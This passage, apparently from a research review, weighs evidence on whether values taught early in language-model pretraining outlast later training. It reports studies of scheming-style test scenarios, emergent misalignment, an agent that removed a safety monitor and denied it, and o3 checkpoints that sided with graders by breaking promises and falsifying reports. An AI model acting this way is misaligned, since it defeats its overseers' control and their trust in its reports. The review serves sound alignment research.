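Their other experiment does not depend on such a defect. The network saw 2,000 of the 10,000 entries in a 100-by-100 table and had to fill in the rest. This is possible if a few underlying patterns generate the table, much as a few tastes might explain many people's film ratings. The researchers trained networks first on a table with ten patterns and then, for 30,000 epochs, on a table with five. Networks with two or three layers filled in the second table worse if they had spent a long time on the first, because they kept using more patterns than the second table needed. Single-layer networks showed no such effect, but only because they guessed missing entries equally badly in every case.

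The harm disappeared when the researchers revealed 3,000 or more entries. With 2,000, many completions fitted the visible entries, and early training influenced which one the network learned. With more entries, the later data determined the completion. Starting with a table of two or five patterns also did no harm.

### Eyesight and values

These experiments are good evidence that the order of training can matter in deep networks, but they concern perception, and some of the controls suggest that values may behave differently. Achille and colleagues also tried turning the early images upside down and scrambling the labels so that, for example, all the cats were labelled as lorries, and neither did lasting harm. Of these deficits, the scrambled labels are the most like bad values, because the network received clear images and learned the wrong response to them. It recovered quickly once the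 labels were corrected.

Replacing the early images with random noise did less damage than blurring them. Blurred images taught the network that photographs have no fine detail, while noise taught it nothing about photographs. The moral equivalent of blurring would be to remove from the training corpus the distinctions that moral judgement needs, such as the difference between a mistake and a lie. Ordinary pretraining leaves no such gap, since base models can represent many moral distinctions.

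The deficits also removed an ability, while developers who teach values early want to preserve a disposition. Even if a network has trouble making up for something it missed early on, an extra early lesson may not outlast later training that contradicts it. The image classifier was also trained on the same pictures many times, whereas a language model is trained on much of its text only once or a few times.

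The table-filling result may be the most relevant to values. Post-training may not determine whether a model learns never to deceive or only never to get caught. If early training influences which rule a network adopts when later data fit both, teaching honesty early could help, even though the lesson would not survive later training that directly contradicted it. Kleinman and colleagues observed early training pushing networks towards a worse solution, and moral rules may not work the same way. Still, this is a more promising argument for early teaching than the idea that old lessons are harder to erase.

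### The order of text in language models

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested whether early text affects later learning in language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Some models spent the first half of training on English, and others spent it on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. All then trained on the same mixture, which was three-quarters English. At every size, the models that had not started on English were worse at predicting it at the end, an effect Harwani and Zheng call primacy bias.

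The models differed in how much English they saw as well as when they saw it. The English-first models spent 87.5 per cent of their steps on English and the others 37.5 per cent. Harwani and Zheng think each half of training was long enough for the models to learn most of what they could, but the largest was trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes in total, little more than one per parameter, so more English might well have helped it at any point. Their remedy, replacing 30 per cent of all updates with batches of English, reduced the gap, but it also raised the share of English from 37.5 to about 56 per cent.

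Their experiments on small image networks are more persuasive, because the main task ran for four times as long as the early phase. The networks first memorised random labels and then learned to classify images properly. Small networks ended up performing worse than ones that skipped the random phase, even though they had lost most of the memorised labels. The harm almost vanished in large networks, which is a reason to doubt that it would matter much in a large language model.

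Sorting text from simple to complex, as Aydin and colleagues propose for model raising, seems to have fairly modest effects on how training unfolds. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orders based on linguistic measures, none of which was designed to teach values. The models went through the same phases of learning with every order. The sorted text made training somewhat more stable in small models, but this advantage was smaller in larger models.

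Some of what models learn early lasts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took directions for character traits from early checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Adding those directions to the activity of the finished assistant still changed how strongly it showed the traits. Early learning is only one possible reason the directions lasted. Flatterers and villains appear throughout a web corpus, so pretraining keeps refreshing these directions, like the reminders in the one-weight model. The experiment also concerns how the model represents a trait, and post-training can leave that representation in place while changing how often the assistant shows the trait.

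### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Researchers have studied forgetting in neural networks since the 1980s. Most work on language models has measured the loss of factual knowledge, according to *CapTrack* (2026), but models can also lose good conduct. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a benchmark in which training aligned models on a series of new tasks reduced their general ability, instruction following and safety.

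The amount of forgetting depends on the new material, as the two-weight model would suggest. In *Objective Matters* (2026), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant on school mathematics had little effect on questionnaire measures of callous and manipulative traits. Most shifts at small and medium training budgets were indistinguishable from chance. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that some examples within a dataset do more damage than others, chiefly those whose answers differ most from the aligned model's own.

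Longer pretraining can make a model's knowledge less secure when the model is later fine-tuned. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, after the same kind of instruction tuning. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 per cent worse on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. In much smaller models trained from scratch, adding a given amount of random noise to the weights damaged predictions more the longer the model had trained. The drop in test scores did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so larger models may need much more training before it does.

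Long training can also make a network worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, because a network can retain what it knows and still be slow to learn more. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded it.

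At first, experience with other languages helped most of the models to learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to get slower. The decline started after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in one with 83 million parameters. A formula fitted to the results predicts the onset:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

Here P is the number of parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. For a billion parameters, T is about 360, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the languages were mixed throughout, so abrupt changes of language are not the only cause.

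This is the best general argument for not leaving values until last, since a network that has become slow to learn may learn them badly. The argument is weaker for current large models, because the formula rests on models far smaller than commercial ones and the measured changes were mostly small. Experiments by Wu and colleagues also showed that post-trained models still learn readily. Even if a model does lose plasticity and learns late lessons badly, that doesn't show how long it will keep early ones.

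### The drift back towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the evidence for alignment elasticity that advocates of early value training cite against late training. The paper divides elasticity into resistance and rebound.

To test resistance, they fine-tuned base models on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a snapshot after each. They then trained earlier snapshots to imitate later ones (forward) and later snapshots to imitate earlier ones (back). Training back produced a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. For one 7-billion-parameter model on general instructions, the training loss was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward. Some other gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the imitated replies are, so it is an imperfect measure of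 how easily a model returns to its old behaviour.

The rebound experiment is closer to what worries developers. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training behaved better at first, but deteriorated faster under the unsafe training and ended up worse. The decline was steep, then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the model returning close to its pretrained state. An experiment with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. Rebound was stronger in larger models and, for one small model, in versions with more pretraining.

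They explain this by treating a language model as a program that compresses its training data. A model of limited size cannot fit everything perfectly. When new data arrive, it gives up more of its fit to small datasets than to large ones, because that costs less overall. The result resembles two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less:

|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

|D| is the size of a dataset, which corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and Δ is how much the model's fit to that dataset worsens. If pretraining used 15 trillion tokens and value training used 10 billion, the fit to the value text would worsen about 1,500 times as much. This is an idealised law, and it relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed that Ji and colleagues name as the main weakness of their theory.

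Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account. They first found that rebound works in both directions, so networks do not resist good values in particular. Base models that they had fine-tuned on misaligned answers returned to normal after a few steps of harmless training.

In Huang and colleagues' theory, the strength of the rebound depends on the model's current state and on how narrow its replies are. In the simplest case, narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words. If every safe reply starts with the same word, the sum is 1. If safe replies start with any of ten words equally often, it is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, and the pull away from safe behaviour is a tenth as strong. To test this, they taught models safe replies that ranged from a fixed template to many styles. Among models with equal safety scores,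 those trained on narrower replies lost their safety faster, even when the next stage of training used general instructions unrelated to safety.

They also found that models do not fully return to their pretrained state. They trained models on one kind of behaviour, reversed it until the behaviour matched the starting point, and then checked how well the models could still predict the text from the first round of training. Before safety training, a 2-billion-parameter model gave the tokens of the safe replies a typical probability of about 25 per cent. After 128 steps of safety training and a full reversal, the figure was about 32 per cent, and after 1,024 steps and a reversal, about 35 per cent. Models with longer first training also relearned the behaviour faster. A pull towards pretraining cannot by itself explain these lasting effects, because it should affect models equally whether their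 first training was long or short.

The traces are encouraging if we want good early lessons to last, but bad lessons can leave traces too. A model that had been misaligned and then corrected became misaligned again after only a few steps of bad training. Huang and colleagues limit their theory to fine-tuning on modest amounts of data and say that its central assumption does not hold for pretraining.

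### Volume or age

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues' result as part of its case that post-training alignment is shallow, and proposes alignment during pretraining instead. The result does support putting more effort into pretraining, which is far larger and more varied than post-training as well as earlier. But Ji and colleagues' theory depends on size. It treats the model as if it had been fitted to all the datasets together, so the order of training does not appear in the equation.

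Their experiments do not separate the two either. The versions of the small model were pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, so they differed in how much text they had seen, but all of it still came before fine-tuning. They also report that cost prevented them from testing elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment.

The four imaginary training runs illustrate the difference. Each has 1,000 billion tokens, including 10 or 20 billion tokens of value text placed at different positions. The table applies the one-weight model to these runs, counting each billion tokens as one step and starting the weight at 0. The first column of results covers the case where all the other text teaches the opposite of the lesson, and the second covers the case where the other text is unrelated to it. The last column gives the stiffness of the value text under the spring law, with 10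 billion tokens counted as 1.

| Schedule | Strength at the end, other text contradicts it | Strength at the end, other text never touches it | Stiffness under the spring law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late block | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Middle block | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Thin spread | about 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Double spread | about 0.02 | 0.64 | 2 |

Placing the lesson earlier in training is disastrous when later text contradicts it and makes no difference in the other columns, whereas doubling the amount of lesson text helps whenever that text is spread out. The experiments with blurred images and incomplete tables suggest that network depth could change this, but the spring law gives no reason to expect it.

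Ji and colleagues' account therefore favors using much more value text, and Huang and colleagues' favors making it more varied. Developers could do either in midtraining, which in some models is large enough to include a great deal of such text. Model raising would do both if the rewriting were varied enough, because it would put values into every document in the corpus. On this evidence, its strength would come much more from the quantity of value text than from starting at the first token.

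## Experiments that put value training earlier

Experiments on toy models and image classifiers don't show what happens when developers start value training earlier in a language model. Since 2023, several groups have trained language models from scratch to test this. Their results mostly favour adding value text, but are less clear about whether to add it early. The best-controlled comparison found an advantage to starting early, though not on every test.

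### Labelling good and bad text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. In their most successful method, an automatic scorer rated every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model still learned from the insults in its corpus, but it also learned which marker went with them. When the researchers started its text with the "good" marker, its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining.

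Other models had ordinary pretraining, with markers only in the last 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens. They generated more toxic text than the model trained with markers throughout. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) also reports a test with prompts designed to provoke bad output. Training with markers throughout always did better than adding them for the final 330 million tokens, and tended to do better than adding them for the final 1.6 billion. But the models given markers late were also trained on less marked text, about a tenth as much in the 330 million case and half as much in the 1.6 billion case. If only the amount of marked text mattered, we would still expect a clear advantage over the models with a tenth as much and a less certain one over those with half.

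### Rewriting the harmful part of the corpus

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) went further and rewrote harmful text. They explicitly compare their method to raising a child, who first learns in a protected setting and later encounters violence and injustice with an adult to explain them. They also propose an "Outer Onion Hypothesis" that later training can peel away risks near a model's surface but not those absorbed early in pretraining.

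Their models had 1.7 billion parameters. A classifier scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and another language model rewrote the moderately harmful ones to add context and explanation. For example, it turned a page showing a souvenir postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The worst pages became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. The researchers then turned those dialogues into articles, which they called moral education.

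All the models received the same post-training, including examples of refusals, and afterwards almost none of them complied with harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety, and tested them again.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
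| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Moral education brought the smallest of the three gains reported by Maini and colleagues, although they say it brought the largest. Its gain was 5.1 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for rewriting and 8.5 for refusals. The moral education articles also came from the same material as the refusals, so part of that gain could be due to repetition.

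The researchers reduced the rate further, to about 8 per cent, by scattering a warning tag through the harmful pages during pretraining and then steering the finished model away from it. As the model writes, a program called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and at each step discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. When the researchers introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30 per cent.

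This is good evidence that pretraining can prepare a model to keep its refusals better through unrelated training, but it is weak evidence about timing, because every model trained on rewritten text saw that text from the start of training, and the tag appeared both earlier and far more often in the pretraining version than in the fine-tuning version.

### Varying the starting point

Sam and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Maini's, used the same materials but varied when they introduced them in the 600-billion-token run. Until the safety material started, the models trained only on the safest pages, and one model trained only on those pages for the whole run. Choosing when to introduce the safety material resembles choosing when to stop sheltering a child and start explaining, a question that the interviews with parents about cocooning and pre-arming could not answer.

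The table shows which starting point gave the safest model. A start at 100 per cent means that the safety material never arrived.

| Test | Ordinary text generation | With SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% (100% was the worst) | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Prompts with optimised adversarial endings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

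SafeBeam depends on a strong association between the tag and harmful content, which may explain why it usually worked best with the earliest start. For ordinary generation, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a stable grasp of language and the world before it can connect safety lessons to what it knows, and that it might learn only a shallow rule if they come too soon. This is plausible and would fit the comparison with children well, but they did not test it.

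Starting later also meant less safety material. Sam and colleagues reply that the models did not become steadily safer as the amount rose, so amount cannot be the whole explanation. More was not always better, but a moderate amount could be best whenever it comes. Each starting point came with exactly one amount, so the data cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. It would have helped to give three models 240 billion tokens of the mixture each, one at the beginning of the run, one in the middle and one at the end, and fill the rest with safe pages.

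Starting value training early did not visibly harm the models' abilities. The average score on seven standard tests was 37.2 per cent for the model that started it at the beginning and 35.6 per cent for the one that started it 60 per cent of the way through training. The models that started early were also slightly less likely to refuse harmless requests.

### Examples of well-behaved AI

Besides refusing to help criminals, a model should behave well itself, which Tice and colleagues tested with two-option scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Adding examples of good AI conduct to the unfiltered training text reduced the base model's misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent, a much larger drop than filtering out text about AI did.

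Other language models wrote the examples, about 2,800 documents for each of 2,671 test questions. The documents included news articles, research papers and textbook chapters. Each described an AI that chose the aligned action in a situation like the one in the question, and explained why it had rejected the alternative. The researchers held out another 1,503 questions, for which the models wrote no documents, to test whether the training would carry over to them.

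They also varied when the examples appeared. Some models were trained on them throughout pretraining and midtraining, and others only in midtraining. A third version was trained on them in an extra billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the run, added at the end. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after identical post-training.

| Treatment | Tokens of examples | Base model, main questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, main questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
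|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 45 | 40 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Text about AI filtered out | None | 31 | 22 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Examples throughout | 5.5 billion | 9 | 6 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Examples in midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6 | 4 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
| Examples in the last 1% only | 0.5 billion | 1 | 1 | 15.2 | 12.6 |

The held-out results are close to the main ones, so the models did more than memorise answers to particular questions. However, the same language model wrote both sets of questions from similar writing about AI safety, so the results are evidence that the training carries over to new scenarios, but not to new kinds of test.

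Adding examples throughout training gave the best result after post-training, but adding them only in the last 1 per cent came within two points on the main questions, with about a tenth of the synthetic text. That difference is only slightly larger than the variation from rewording the questions. The three-point gap on the held-out questions is somewhat more reliable. A developer with a finished base model could therefore get most of the benefit without training a new one.

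The last two rows of the table are more informative about timing, because those models saw the same amount of the same kind of text. The later, more concentrated version did nine points better on each set of questions after post-training. Midtraining is only slightly earlier than the last 1 per cent, so we can learn little from this about starting value training at the first token, but it doesn't support the idea that earlier is always better.

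The results look different for durability. Post-training raised the rate of misaligned choices by about 4 points in the model that saw examples throughout training, by 14 in the model that saw them at the end, and by 18 in the midtraining model. The first model also saw eleven times as much of this text, so either the timing or the amount could explain its smaller increase.

Tice and colleagues then trained the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The differences between the models remained, and none of the models returned to its level from before post-training. By contrast, the models in *Safety Pretraining* became less likely to refuse requests during mathematics training. This suggests that a habit of choosing between two described actions may withstand further training better than a habit of refusing requests.

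The examples did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned four of them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and no kind of pretraining was consistently better than the others. After the financial fine-tuning, the model trained on millions of accounts of good AI conduct generated a response saying it would impose absolute censorship if it ruled the world. If early examples had tied the model's abilities to good values, as model raising is meant to do, we would expect at least some resistance to the fine-tuning.

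Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction in midtraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion, but it improved the test scores much less than the targeted documents did. They suggest that many of the tokens in fiction go to scenery and plot, and that a model of this size may be unable to apply a lesson from a river journey to a question about shutdown. Stories are closer than targeted documents to how children learn values, so this result is weak evidence against training models the same way.

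It may also reveal a weakness of the test. Every question describes two actions, and the model answers with a letter. It does not have to notice a moral issue, come up with the options or carry one out over many steps. It can do well by predicting how a story about a good AI assistant would continue, which is closer to portraying a good character than to having one by default. Tice and colleagues accept that they measured a tendency, not what a model would do with tools and a long task, which their models could not handle.

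The ordinary 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model had a fuller course of training but no such examples added. It made misaligned choices on the main questions 15.2 per cent of the time, the same rate as the model given the examples in the last 1 per cent of training. Better conventional training may therefore achieve much the same on this test. Because each model cost about $35,000 to train, the researchers trained only one of each kind and could not measure how much results vary from run to run.

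### Shielding or explained exposure

Developers can also leave bad text in without comment, rather than filter it out or explain it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to a clean corpus. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on mixtures containing between 0 and 25 per cent 4chan text, and kept the amount of clean text the same.

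The base models became more toxic, as one would expect, but they also became easier to correct. The table compares the clean model with the one trained with 10 per cent forum text, on prompts about demographic groups. Higher scores mean more toxic replies.

| Correction applied | Clean text only | 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
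| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means finding the direction in the network's activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity away from it while the model writes. Li and colleagues explain its success by how concepts share space inside a network. A network has more concepts to store than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If v₁ is the direction for toxicity, its entanglement is the largest overlap with any other concept:

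E = max |v₁ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept j

Each direction has length 1, so if E is 0.9, pushing the activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.9 units along the direction of some other concept, perhaps one the model needs for ordinary conversation. If E is 0.3, the side effect is a third as large. Li and colleagues found that in a very small network, a concept's entanglement fell as its share of the training data rose. In the larger models, simple classifiers that read the network's activity also recognised toxic text slightly better after the models had trained on the forum.

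For steering, the benefit was greatest at around 10 per cent forum text and weakened beyond that. Strong steering also made the model trained with forum text noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The large gains came from steering and preference tuning, while supervised fine-tuning helped only a little. Toxicity is also an unusually easy vice to locate because it often shows in the choice of words, whereas a lie can be worded politely.

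Tice and colleagues unexpectedly found something similar. They trained one model on examples of badly behaved AI throughout pretraining, and as a base model it made misaligned choices 51 per cent of the time. After post-training the rate was 26.9 per cent, lower than the 34.9 per cent of the model with no added examples. When the bad examples came only in midtraining or the last 1 per cent, the rate after post-training was about 45 per cent. Early bad examples seem to have made the model easier to correct, while late ones made it more misaligned. There was only one model of each kind, so this could be due to chance.

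The results on shielding appear to conflict. Training only on safe pages made models worse than training on ordinary web text in Maini and colleagues' experiment, and produced the least safe base model in Sam and colleagues', but removing text about AI helped in Tice and colleagues'. I think this is mostly because the tests require different things. A model has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it, and one that has seen only harmless pages gets little practice at recognising harm. Tice and colleagues' filter left human wrongdoing in the corpus and removed text that sets expectations about how an AI behaves.

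Explained exposure did better than shielding in both settings. It also made shielding nearly redundant. Once Tice and colleagues had added good examples throughout, filtering out the text about AI as well made no clear difference after post-training (15.6 per cent on the main questions with the filter, 13.2 per cent without it). It is harder to say whether explanation is better than raw exposure followed by strong correction, because Li and colleagues did not test an explained version of the forum posts.

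### The same text, early or late

The most direct test of model raising came in August 2026, from a team that included Roland Aydin, who had proposed the idea. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Another language model read roughly a tenth of the documents and inserted short comments, averaging 53 tokens, in which a first-person narrator reflected on the text so far in light of a written constitution. The annotated text was half harmful and half harmless.

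The researchers trained one model on these reflections throughout pretraining. They trained another on the same reflections only in midtraining, when they gave it the annotated documents again but had it learn only from the reflections. Both models therefore learned from exactly the same tokens, which removes the difference in quantity that complicates the earlier studies. Two comparison models had no reflections, and one of those did not learn from the harmful documents either.

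The early model followed the constitution better, especially on hard questions. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, it chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining model. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the midtraining model and both comparison models favoured learning and creativity. In a smaller experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantage on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. Small experiments may therefore understate what early training can do, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

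By contrast, every model with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than both comparison models, and the midtraining model did as well as the early one or slightly better. Starting at the first token therefore seems unnecessary for a developer who mainly wants reliable refusals.

The early advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when post-training used replies in the same reflective style as the comments. With ordinary replies, the assistant did not take on the narrator's values. Minder and colleagues call this link between assistant and narrator persona binding. In one test, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited the missing article at 21 per cent of its usual rate, on average, while a model without reflections never did. The citations must have come from pretraining, though they do not show that the model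 would act on the article.

The researchers also trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Values weakened in all of them, though the models given value training earlier stayed ahead. Refusals weakened more, and compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought compliance back to about 2 per cent. Repeating safety examples helped more here than starting value training early, much as the one-weight model would suggest.

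Earlier timing may not explain the early model's lead. That model saw the reflections alongside documents it was still learning, while the midtraining model had already learned the documents and was trained only on the reflections. This difference could matter, because in the smaller experiment the reflections did little for constitution following when the researchers stopped the model from learning the harmful documents themselves. The benefit may come from learning a document and its reflection together, at any stage of training. Late reflections may also have changed the weights less, because the learning rate falls during midtraining. Separately, the researchers scored values by the probability a model gave to each listed option, which has the same weakness as Tice and colleagues' two-option questions.

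The smaller experiment also tested reflections written in the third person. The resulting model followed the constitution about as closely as one trained without reflections. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that grammatical person mattered little, but the post-training replies were in the first person, so a third-person commentator may have been harder for the model to associate with the assistant.

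### Larger models and contrary examples

Nobody has yet published a comparison of this kind that starts at the first token of pretraining and uses a model close to commercial size. The largest relevant experiments start from existing base models and add value text in midtraining. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) did this with models of up to 110 billion parameters in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*.

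The researchers invented a shipping office in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who minimise cost. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time if it had been trained on the cost documents.

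This is the clearest support so far for one of the better arguments for early teaching, that it can determine which of two rules a model learns when later training is consistent with both. But the effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured profit, the charter model's rate fell from 90 to 13 per cent. The model still described and endorsed the rules about as much as before when asked about the charter in conversation.

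What the models learned also carried over poorly to rules that the later examples left out. Training on text about the whole charter raised compliance with two such rules from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter model. Baines and colleagues cite an OpenAI study from March 2026 in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during later reasoning training.

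These results count against relying on midtraining alone. They are less decisive about values taught from the start, since 190 million tokens about an imaginary charter provide much less training in values than a rewritten corpus would. Profit is also a familiar motive, so a model could pick it up again from a few hints. Still, real post-training is likely to contain at least a few examples that reward the wrong thing, and a method that fails when 2 per cent of examples do so would need a lot of help.

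### Earlier, mixed or more

Distinguishing the three meanings of interleaving makes it easier to see what we can conclude from these comparisons. In the table, "mixed" means the value text was spread more thinly among other text.

| Comparison | Earlier? | More mixed? | More value text? | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues: markers throughout or in the last tenth | Yes | No | Yes, about 10 times | Throughout |
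| Sam and colleagues: start at 0% or 60% | Yes | No | Yes, 2.5 times | Depends on the decoder |
| Tice and colleagues: examples throughout or in the last 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes, 11 times | Throughout, by a little |
| Tice and colleagues: examples in midtraining or in the last 1% | Slightly | Yes | No | The last 1% |
| Minder and colleagues: reflections throughout or in midtraining | Yes | Yes | No | Throughout for values, midtraining (slightly) for jailbreaks |

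Only the experiments in the last two rows hold the amount of value text fixed, and their results point in different directions. They also used different material and tests, and the midtraining examples in Tice and colleagues' study came too late to count as an early upbringing. Minder and colleagues' result is therefore the strongest evidence here on timing. It makes an early start more credible for values than the theory of forgetting alone would, at least in models of 3 billion parameters with matching post-training.

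The evidence that the quantity of value text matters is indirect. Adding such text helped in almost every study, but no study changed the amount while keeping its position and spread the same. No study has tested mixing separately either. Minder and colleagues' design could be used to test it by adding a model trained on all the reflections in a single block halfway through pretraining, while it is still learning the documents they comment on. If that model matched the one trained with reflections throughout, spreading them out would be unnecessary. If it only matched the midtraining model, regular repetition would explain the early model's values better than an early start would.

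## Teaching reasons and rewarding conduct in language models

The comments that Minder and colleagues added to their corpus gave reasons as well as verdicts. Part of the comparison with childhood is the claim that children adopt rules that adults explain, but if adults enforce a rule without explaining it, children obey it only while someone is watching. If language models learn in the same way, how developers teach values may matter as much as when they teach them.

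### What internalisation could mean for a network

A model's statement that it has internalised a rule is weaker evidence than its conduct, because a model trained on millions of sincere statements can produce one however it later behaves. We can say that a model has internalised a rule if it follows the rule when it believes nobody is observing, when breaking the rule would earn more reward, and in situations unlike its training. Internalisation in this sense is a matter of degree and does not require the model to feel anything.

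These tests reveal different faults. A model that behaves well only under observation has learned the "don't get caught" rule that Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed. A model that stops behaving well when the reward changes has learned to do whatever is rewarded. A model that misbehaves in an unfamiliar situation may instead have learned too narrow a rule, such as not blackmailing people whose emails it has read.

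Observation is the hardest of these conditions to vary. The mothers in Kochanska's studies could leave the room, but a model told that nobody is monitoring it may suspect a test. Incidents outside tests are informative but rare. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions one that OpenAI disclosed in October, in which one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. That is a clear failure, but a single case doesn't show how often conduct depends on oversight.

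### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader is the program or model that scores attempts. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell the two apart.

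Researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on synthetic memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on similar documents with the preferences swapped. Each copy was trained on about 20 million tokens of these documents, none of which described an AI acting on the preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly likes, the model's beliefs about the grader are determining the choice.

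The researchers had to give the two parties conflicting preferences because a simpler design had failed. When the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it, so a model that wrote code to suit the grader might have been trying to please its users.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The conflicts concerned style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents put two of those other parties in conflict. The model had therefore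 become more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to authority in general.

The researchers then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke it.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
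|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentages can understate a change when they are close to 0 or 100, so for the style tests the researchers compared odds on a logarithmic scale. If p and q are the rates under the two sets of documents, the gap is

Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

For the promises, this gives about 0.75 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. So swapping the two parties' wishes so that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's by almost 70.

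The late version clearly fails the test of contrary reward. Before reading any documents, it broke the promise at about the 87 per cent rate shown in the table. Reading that OpenAI's leadership strictly demanded honesty barely changed this when the grader rewarded finishing the task, but the model almost stopped breaking the promise after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports.

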